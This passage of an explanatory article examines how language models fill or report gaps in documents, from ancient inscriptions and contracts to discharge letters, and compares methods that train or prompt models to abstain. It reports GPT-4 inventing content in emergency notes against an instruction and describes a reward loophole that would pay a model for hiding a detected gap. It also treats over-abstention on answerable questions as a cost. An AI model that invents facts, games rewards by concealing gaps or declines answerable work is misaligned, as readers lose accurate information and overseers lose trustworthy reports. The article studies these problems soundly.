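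These percentages can't be compared with the 88.3% for contracts, because picking one of four answers is much easier than writing an event from scratch. But they show that success with one kind of document doesn't predict accuracy with another.

### Damaged inscriptions

Scholars who edit ancient inscriptions have long marked their inferences by putting square brackets around letters they have supplied. They use a hyphen or full stop for each missing letter they cannot restore. A reader can see which letters are on the stone, although the brackets don't show how sure the editor was.

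*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) presents Ithaca, a model for ancient Greek inscriptions. It is designed to give historians up to 20 possible restorations, ranked by probability, so that they can decide among them. For six missing letters in an Athenian inscription, its first suggestion correctly completed the word for "alliance", and its other suggestions included "assembly".

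The researchers measured accuracy by hiding one to ten characters of undamaged text. Ithaca's first suggestion was right 61.8% of the time. Two specialists scored 25.3% without the model and 71.7% when they could consult its list of 20 suggestions. That is about 10 percentage points better than the model alone, so the specialists were evidently not just accepting its first suggestion. The list can also mislead, because in about 22% of cases none of the 20 suggestions was right.

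An inference can easily become part of the record, as happened in Ithaca's training text. Assael and colleagues kept the letters that editors had supplied in square brackets so that the model would have more text to learn from. Ithaca therefore learned partly from earlier scholars' guesses, and if those guesses relied too heavily on standard phrases, its suggestions may too.

A successor for Latin, Aeneas, can also handle gaps of unknown length. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), the right restoration is among its top 20 suggestions 73% of the time for gaps of up to ten characters, but this falls to 58% when the length is unknown. In a study with 23 historians, they did best when they had both the model's predictions and a list of similar inscriptions to check them against.

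Aeneas also gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one. Historians have long disagreed about the date of the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements. For this text, Aeneas produced a small peak at 10–1 BCE and a larger one at 10–20 CE, matching the two main theories. Averaging the two would have given a date that neither theory supports.

### The same inference, with and without a label

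A model may use the same reasoning to restore an inscription as to invent a dose. These studies differ from plausibility-filling in how people set up the task and use the result. The researchers marked where the text was missing or described what the hidden clause had to settle, so the models did not have to discover the gap. They also measured accuracy on hidden text of the same kind, and everyone involved knew that the output was an inference. None of these safeguards were in place when GPT-4 filled the gaps in the San Francisco emergency notes.

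### Why 90% accuracy does not justify 90% confidence

Accuracy on the 119 contracts averaged 87% but varied widely. The table shows the six models' combined accuracy for some types of contract, for clauses that followed the usual commercial or legal rule, and for clauses that reversed it.

| Contract or clause | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Promissory notes | 98% |
| Credit facilities | 95% |
| Employment agreements | 76% |
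| Indemnification provisions | 61% |
| Clause follows the usual rule | 93.6% |
| Clause reverses the usual rule | 59.8% |

A language model decided which clauses reversed the usual rule, so Arbel and Hoffman treat the last two figures as suggestive. If they are right, about 18% of the clauses were unusual. For a group of contracts in which a share *u* of the hidden clauses is unusual, the expected accuracy is

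93.6% − 33.8% × *u*

If half the clauses were unusual, accuracy would be about 77%. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 87% would be well calibrated across the original 119 contracts, like Dawid's forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day. But it would be overconfident by 27 percentage points on the unusual clauses. With a confidence target of 75%, it would answer every time, even though it should abstain on the unusual clauses.

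The missing clause may be the only unusual thing about a contract. One licence in the study allowed the licensee to pass its rights on to anyone without asking the licensor, the reverse of normal practice. If the rest of such a licence looks ordinary, more knowledge of ordinary licences will make a model more confident in the wrong answer. Lawyers have the same problem, and most of those who got the bottle dispute wrong assumed that the customer had to pay only for signed orders, which is common but not what these parties had agreed.

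There is also no reliable way to spot the difficult cases beforehand. For the yes-or-no questions, Arbel and Hoffman tried using two weaker models to predict which disputes would be hard, and found no reliable gain overall. Quoting the accuracy for the type of contract is more useful than quoting the overall average, since accuracy is 61% for indemnification clauses and 87% overall. But the figure for each type is still an average, and an individual promissory note can also contain an unusual term.

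Asking several models gives less protection than it seems to. All six models missed the same five of the 119 contracts, and on two of those five they all chose the same wrong answer. If their errors had been independent, all six would have missed the same contract about four times in a million. A further check classified each of the five clauses as reversing a usual rule. Agreement between models is therefore good evidence of what is customary, but much weaker evidence that the parties to a particular contract followed custom.

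Arbel and Hoffman stress that a score of about 60% on unusual clauses is still higher than that of any human group in their study. However, the human readers saw only the three original contracts, and the lawyers scored 59% on those, so the advantage is small.

It is also unclear how far these figures apply to gaps that nobody created on purpose. Parties tend to write down what isn't obvious, which could make hidden clauses harder to predict than terms they left out. But they also tend to settle disputes with a predictable outcome, so the gaps that reach a court may be unusually hard to predict. Sometimes the parties left a question open because they could not agree, so there is no missing term to recover, and a predicted term would describe an agreement that never existed.

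### What the label should include

A model that refuses to fill any gap can withhold useful information. If it reports only that a clause is missing from a promissory note, it leaves out a prediction that is right 98% of the time. A lawyer could use that prediction to decide what to look for or whether a dispute is worth pursuing.

If a summary of the unusual licence fills the gap without a label, stating that the licensee needs permission, anyone who later works only from the summary cannot tell that the original was incomplete. These errors would also tend to replace unusual terms with standard ones, so a large archive of such summaries would make the contracts look more alike than they were.

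Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat a model's prediction as evidence that the other side can contest. The party relying on it would disclose the model and version, the prompt, the settings and any tools the model could use. The opposing party could then run its own query, and the judge would weigh the results and give reasons for the decision. Parties could also agree on a model in advance, in what Arbel and Hoffman call a "Choice of Model" clause. If the clause names a panel of models, it has to cover cases where no answer wins a majority, which happened on 8 of the 119 contracts.

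In their example, a model gives an 87% probability that a forecast binds the customer and 11% that it does not. This gives the reader more information than the answer alone, but the experiments scored only which option a model chose, so they do not show whether such probabilities are calibrated.

A label also has to show what the inference is based on. For the discharge letter, a model could write: "The dose line is missing from the scan. 5 mg is a common dose, but nothing else in the letter indicates what this patient takes." If the letter mentioned that the ward had started treatment cautiously because of the patient's age, 2.5 mg would become more likely. The model should then point to that sentence so the doctor can judge the clue herself before she rings the ward.

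## Methods that make models report gaps, and what they cost

Developers can encourage answers like this one by changing what training rewards, adding a check outside the answer, or changing the prompt and the documents. Researchers usually measure how often the model abstains, which is easier to score than a well-labelled inference. They also need to measure over-abstention, because a model could avoid filling gaps by declining every request.

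### Paying for "I don't know"

The simplest change to right-or-wrong training is to give "I don't know" its own reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small open models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I don't know" earned a fixed amount *r*. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so abstaining is better whenever *p* is below (1 + *r*)/2. This threshold works like a confidence target that isn't stated in the question.

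The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options each, and Jha and colleagues added a fifth, "I don't know". The table shows the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined after training with four values of *r*.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even probability | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
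| Before training | | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model never gains by declining when *r* is −0.5, and neither model declined at that setting. Granite got about 47% of the questions right when it had to answer every one. If it couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones, answering would score about −0.06 on average, and it would do better to decline everything whenever *r* was higher. Qwen was right about 67% of the time, so the same threshold for Qwen would be 0.35, just above the highest reward in the table.

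At 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell by 17.0 points compared with the untrained model, but its right answers also fell by 17.4, so it lost about one right answer for each error it avoided. That trade could be worthwhile for prescriptions but not for quiz questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The method failed on mathematics problems without answer options because the untrained Granite model almost never abstained on them. Training sampled eight responses to each question and reinforced the better ones. At an abstention rate of 0.03%, only about one set of eight in 400 would contain an "I don't know" to reinforce. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first training the model to imitate examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". It then declined 39% of the problems but solved only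 35%, compared with 66% after reinforcement learning alone.

All these questions had answers, so the study concerns gaps in the model's knowledge and ability. As with right-or-wrong scoring, a model can learn from this reward to report gaps in a source only if the answer key records what the supplied text states.

### Judge-Then-Solve

Gu and colleagues trained on problems with missing premises, so their answer key did depend on the supplied text. Models trained with a simple reward for abstaining still sometimes detected a gap and answered anyway. The researchers' remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model lists the information it has and checks whether anything necessary is missing. If it judges the question unanswerable, it must stop reasoning at once and explain what is missing.

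The model first learns this format by imitating 1,091 examples that GPT-5.2 wrote. Reinforcement learning then gives it one point for following the format and one for acting consistently with its own judgment of whether the question is complete. A response that earns both points also receives a task reward, which depends on whether the question was actually complete.

| Question | What the model does | Format | Consistency | Task | Total |
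|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Rules it unanswerable and abstains | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Incomplete | Rules it answerable and answers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Complete | Rules it answerable and is right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Complete | Rules it answerable and is wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Complete | Rules it unanswerable and abstains | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Either | Acts against its own ruling | 1 | 0 | none | 1 |

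Only failures receive a further term, between −0.1 and 0.1, which favours shorter responses to incomplete questions and longer responses to complete ones.

These totals keep the same two-thirds threshold for abstaining as the simple reward. But a model can no longer do well by noting a gap and then answering, because acting against its own ruling earns only 1 point.

The table compares Judge-Then-Solve with methods that need fewer resources. "Told to check" means the prompt told a model with no extra training to check first that it had all the necessary information.

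| Method | DeepSeek 14B: abstained on incomplete | DeepSeek 14B: answered complete | Qwen3 30B: abstained on incomplete | Qwen3 30B: answered complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.6% | 100% | 21.1% | 100% |
| Untrained, told to check | 52.7% | 99.6% | 65.8% | 98.8% |
| Simple reward | 52.7% | 99.4% | 63.6% | 99.0% |
| Imitation, simple reward and length term | 61.1% | 97.7% | 69.2% | 98.4% |
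| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 92.4% | 72.4% | 94.7% |

After Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstained more than 99% of the time when they noticed a gap. Nearly all the remaining failures came from failing to notice the gap. DeepSeek missed it in 11% of incomplete questions, and Qwen3 in 27%. Responses were also much shorter. DeepSeek's average on incomplete questions fell from 2,606 tokens to 349.

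The explicit ruling helps some models more than others. Compared with the row above it in the table, it raised DeepSeek's correct abstentions by 27 points and its over-abstention by 5. It raised Qwen3's correct abstentions by 3 points and its over-abstention by nearly 4, so Qwen3 hardly improved overall.

On complete questions, DeepSeek's correct rate fell from 91.8% to 86.8% and Qwen3's from 97.5% to 93.4%, which Gu and colleagues call a mild trade-off. But these rates seem to cover only the questions that a model answered, because one intermediate version of Qwen3 has a correct rate of 89.0% even though it answered only 76.8% of the questions. If so, the share of all complete questions solved fell to about 80% for DeepSeek and about 88% for Qwen3.

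Over-abstention matters most when gaps are rare. Suppose an office processes 10,000 discharge letters, of which 100 are incomplete. At DeepSeek's rates, Judge-Then-Solve would catch about 89 of the incomplete letters but also flag about 750 complete ones. The instruction to check would catch only 53 and raise about 40 false alarms. An office that could not check 750 letters by hand might prefer the instruction, even though it misses almost half the gaps. These rates come from short questions, so the numbers would differ for real letters, but over-abstention would still be a problem when gaps are rare.

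The training problems were mainly mathematical, but the tests also included history, science and medical diagnosis, so the gains extend beyond the subject of the training. However, Gu and colleagues ran each training configuration only once. They also checked whether learning from incomplete problems harms performance on difficult complete ones, and found that with the simple reward it did not. The share of competition problems that Qwen3 solved at least once in eight attempts went from 86.4% to 86.9%, and DeepSeek's went from 76.7% to 77.8%.

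### Rewarding a model for stopping

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) begins by comparing reasoning models with people. The 83 participants in the analysis spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models wrote at least as much for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, even though they usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning.

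Their reward penalises whatever a model writes after that point. A language model reads the reasoning sentence by sentence and finds the first sentence, number *k* out of *n*, that says information is missing. The reward is

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*

where *a* is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. If no sentence mentions missing information, the last term is zero. Suppose a model notes in sentence 10 that the dose is missing, continues to sentence 40 and then correctly abstains. It earns 0.625. If it had stopped at sentence 12, it would have earned about 0.92.

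The formula has a loophole that could let a model earn a higher reward by not mentioning the gap. A wrong answer earns 0.5 if the model never mentions the gap, but only 0.125 if it mentions the gap in sentence 10 of 40. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked whether models used a related trick, mentioning the gap later, and found that the models mostly shortened their reasoning instead.

They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. In the results, correct abstention rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points, though the figure in the abstract is 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A plain penalty on length shortened the reasoning further but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

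Abstention also improved with a reward that ignored length and gave 1 for any correct response, including a correct abstention. On AbstentionBench questions other than those with subjective answers or false premises, this simpler reward raised the smaller models' rate of correct abstention from 69% to 85%, while the new reward raised it to 77%. But the simpler reward lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 72% to 69%, and the new reward left it unchanged. Most of the improvement in abstention therefore seems to come from including unanswerable questions in the training data, where they made up about 60% of the questions. The efficiency term makes the models quicker and less likely to abstain when they should answer.

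After this training, Qwen3-4B still declined a considerable share of answerable questions, 18.4% on a separate set. An alternative method, based on the probes of Liu and colleagues, interrupted the model's reasoning once a question looked unanswerable. With this method, the model declined 33.3% of the answerable questions and identified no more of the unanswerable ones than the untrained model did.

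Tsvilodub and colleagues excluded questions longer than 2,048 tokens, roughly three pages. A model can reasonably stop as soon as something seems to be missing from a problem of a few sentences, but doing the same with a long report could cause over-abstention, because a figure missing from page two may be in an appendix.

### Rewarding an honest percentage

All these rewards teach a model to choose between answering and declining. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained models to give an answer together with a probability, *q*, that it is right. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

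*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The second part is the simpler version of the Brier score. If the answer's true probability of being right is *p*, the expected reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the most probable answer. For the discharge letter, "5 mg, 60% sure" has an expected reward of 0.36, "5 mg, certain" has 0.20, and "2.5 mg, 10% sure" has 0.01. The reward needs both parts, because with the Brier term alone a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would get a perfect score.

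Damani and colleagues report that this training substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on kinds of questions the training did not cover. Ordinary right-or-wrong training made calibration worse.

A percentage also lets the reader choose the threshold. A model trained with a fixed reward for "I don't know" has a fixed level of caution, and a reader who needs a different level has to retrain it. If a model instead gives an answer with 60% confidence, one office can use it as a lead while another ignores everything below 95%. The model always answers, so it can't over-abstain, but readers have to decide which answers are reliable enough to use.

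When a document is incomplete, though, the office needs to know what is missing as well as "5 mg, 60% sure." The reward concerns only whether the dose is right, so a model can earn all of it without mentioning that the dose line is missing. A developer could apply the same formula to a second claim, that the letter states the dose, and train on letters with lines removed. That would reward a model for being 60% sure of the dose and nearly certain that the letter doesn't state it.

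### Combining confidence with a sufficiency check

Some methods leave the model unchanged and use a separate program to decide whether to show its answer. In the program Joren and colleagues built, a smaller model, FLAMe, classifies the retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question, and the answering model rates its own confidence. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these two signals into a probability that the answer is wrong. The program withholds the answer if that probability is too high.

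The result was measured by coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are right). Lowering coverage usually raises selective accuracy, and the operator can choose the balance without retraining.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require several documents, adding the sufficiency signal to confidence raised Gemma 2 27B's selective accuracy by more than 10% when the program answered only the safest questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% when the program answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the regression gave the sufficiency signal no weight.

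Models often answered questions correctly from memory when the text was insufficient, so Joren and colleagues did not withhold all such answers. This makes sense if the aim is to give as many right answers as possible, but the program will then show a confident answer from memory in the same form as one from the document. The sufficiency label would be more useful to the doctor's office if the program displayed it with a note such as "the letter does not appear to state this".

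This approach suits long documents better than the training methods do, since it was designed for retrieved text and Joren and colleagues tested it on up to 6,000 tokens. But FLAMe can read only short passages, so the program splits the text into pieces of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole text sufficient if any one piece is. If page one gives the number of tablets and page nine gives their strength, no single piece is sufficient, and the program would wrongly treat the daily dose as missing.

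Joren and colleagues also trained the models themselves on examples with "I don't know" as the answer. The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

### A policy that reads the commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that a question is answerable, using signals from inside the language model. The network's inputs are the separate contributions of 16 to 64 components from the Commit-Abstain Circuit, plus summary figures such as their average. The system abstains if the estimate is below a threshold.

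Across ten models and three sets of questions, the network made the right choice 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. A network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit scored about as well as the margins, so the gain depends on which components the network is trained on.

Most of the gain comes from a drop in false abstentions, from 32.0% of answerable questions to 12.7%. If the test contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, unsupported answers fell only from about 30% of unanswerable questions to about 25%. The network is therefore a good remedy for over-abstention but does much less to reduce unsupported answers.

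It also worked without retraining on two further sets of questions, where it improved on the margin by an average of 6.9 points. It did better for all twelve models tested, including two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so nobody can use it on a model available only through a company's interface. It also produces only one verdict, just before the response begins. That suits a short question about a passage, but a summary of a ten-page report may not reach a gap until its fifth paragraph.

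### Instructions to abstain

Telling a model to abstain takes the least effort of these methods, and in Gu and colleagues' comparison it did as well as training with the simple reward. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested such an instruction on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions. Ten were answerable from the supplied text. The others had missing or contradictory evidence, or came with pressure to give a confident answer.

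The instruction reduced unsupported answers from 38% to 0% for GPT-4o-mini, from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o also each declined one of the ten answerable questions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. In Gu and colleagues' larger comparison, models that were told to check for missing information declined about 1% or fewer of the complete questions.

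How well instructions work also depends on the model's ability to follow them. On 100 questions with no supporting text, where only abstaining counted as correct, both GPT-4o models always abstained, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained only 62 times.

Hintsanen therefore added a gate, a program that blocks weakly supported answers. It averages three measures between 0 and 1: how often three responses to the same question agree, how similar the response is after the question is reworded, and what share of the response's content words appears in the supplied text. If the average is below 0.45, the gate blocks the answer. On its own, the gate blocked no answerable questions, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still gave an unsupported answer to 70% of the questions with contradictory sources. The models consistently repeated the answer from one source.

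An invented dose could pass the gate in the same way. If the model answers "The patient takes 5 mg of amlodipine" every time, both consistency measures are close to 1. Most of the answer's words also appear in the letter, and the figure, the only one that matters, counts no more than the others. The gate could catch the invented dose only if the model's guesses varied.

An instruction is easy to add to a prompt for a long document, but the evidence from real documents is less encouraging. GPT-4 filled gaps in the San Francisco emergency notes despite an instruction to add nothing, though the instruction didn't ask it to report what was missing. Asking for a list of missing information would at least give the model a way to report gaps, but Hintsanen's results come from short questions and don't show how well this would work on a clinical note.

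### Placeholders and quotations

The software that prepares a document often has better information about a gap than the model does. If a scanner fails on page two of three, the program can insert "page 2 of 3 could not be scanned" where the page would have been. The model then doesn't have to infer from the surrounding text that something is missing. In AbsenceBench, placeholders helped models find deleted lines, but those models also had the original document and an instruction to look for deletions.

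An accurate placeholder should cause little over-abstention because, unlike an instruction to be cautious, it gives the model no general reason to decline. In the study of missing images by Asadi and colleagues, however, a false line about the number of attachments led models to invent content. A program should therefore insert a placeholder only after checking what the model received. Placeholders also can't help with a gap the software doesn't detect, such as a dose the ward doctor forgot to write down.

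A developer can also require a quotation for each fact. The model has to copy the words that state the dose, and an ordinary program then searches the letter for them. If the words are not there, the program rejects the answer. Checking that words are present is easier than checking that a fact is absent, and it works on a document of any length.

But a matching quotation shows only that the words appear in the source. The model could quote "amlodipine. Dose:" in support of 5 mg, and the search would succeed. Fan and colleagues found the same weakness in citations, which often led to a real source that did not support the claim. For a dose, the program could also require the quotation to contain the figure. Strict matching would cause some over-abstention, because scanned text may contain misread characters. It would also reject facts that the text implies but does not state, such as a daily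 dose of 5 mg from "two 2.5 mg tablets each morning". A better rule would let the model quote both numbers and show the calculation.

### From one question to a whole document

Most of these methods make one decision per question, but an incomplete document usually contains most of what the reader wants. If an office asks for twelve details from a discharge letter and only the dose is missing, declining the whole request would withhold eleven available facts, while treating it as answerable would make the model more likely to invent the dose.

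A model could treat each detail as a separate question, but false alarms would then add up. Suppose it wrongly reports a detail as missing 5.3% of the time, Qwen3's rate after Judge-Then-Solve. If these errors were independent, about 48% of complete letters would have at least one false report. With only an instruction to check, the same model's rate is 1.2%, which would reduce that share to about 13%. A low rate of over-abstention therefore matters more in a form with many fields than in the benchmarks.

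False reports of this kind are easier to resolve than a refusal of the whole letter, because each one names a specific detail to look for. A program could also search the text again or send only those fields to a second model before involving a person. A summary, however, has no preset list of fields, so the system first has to decide which details a complete document should have contained.
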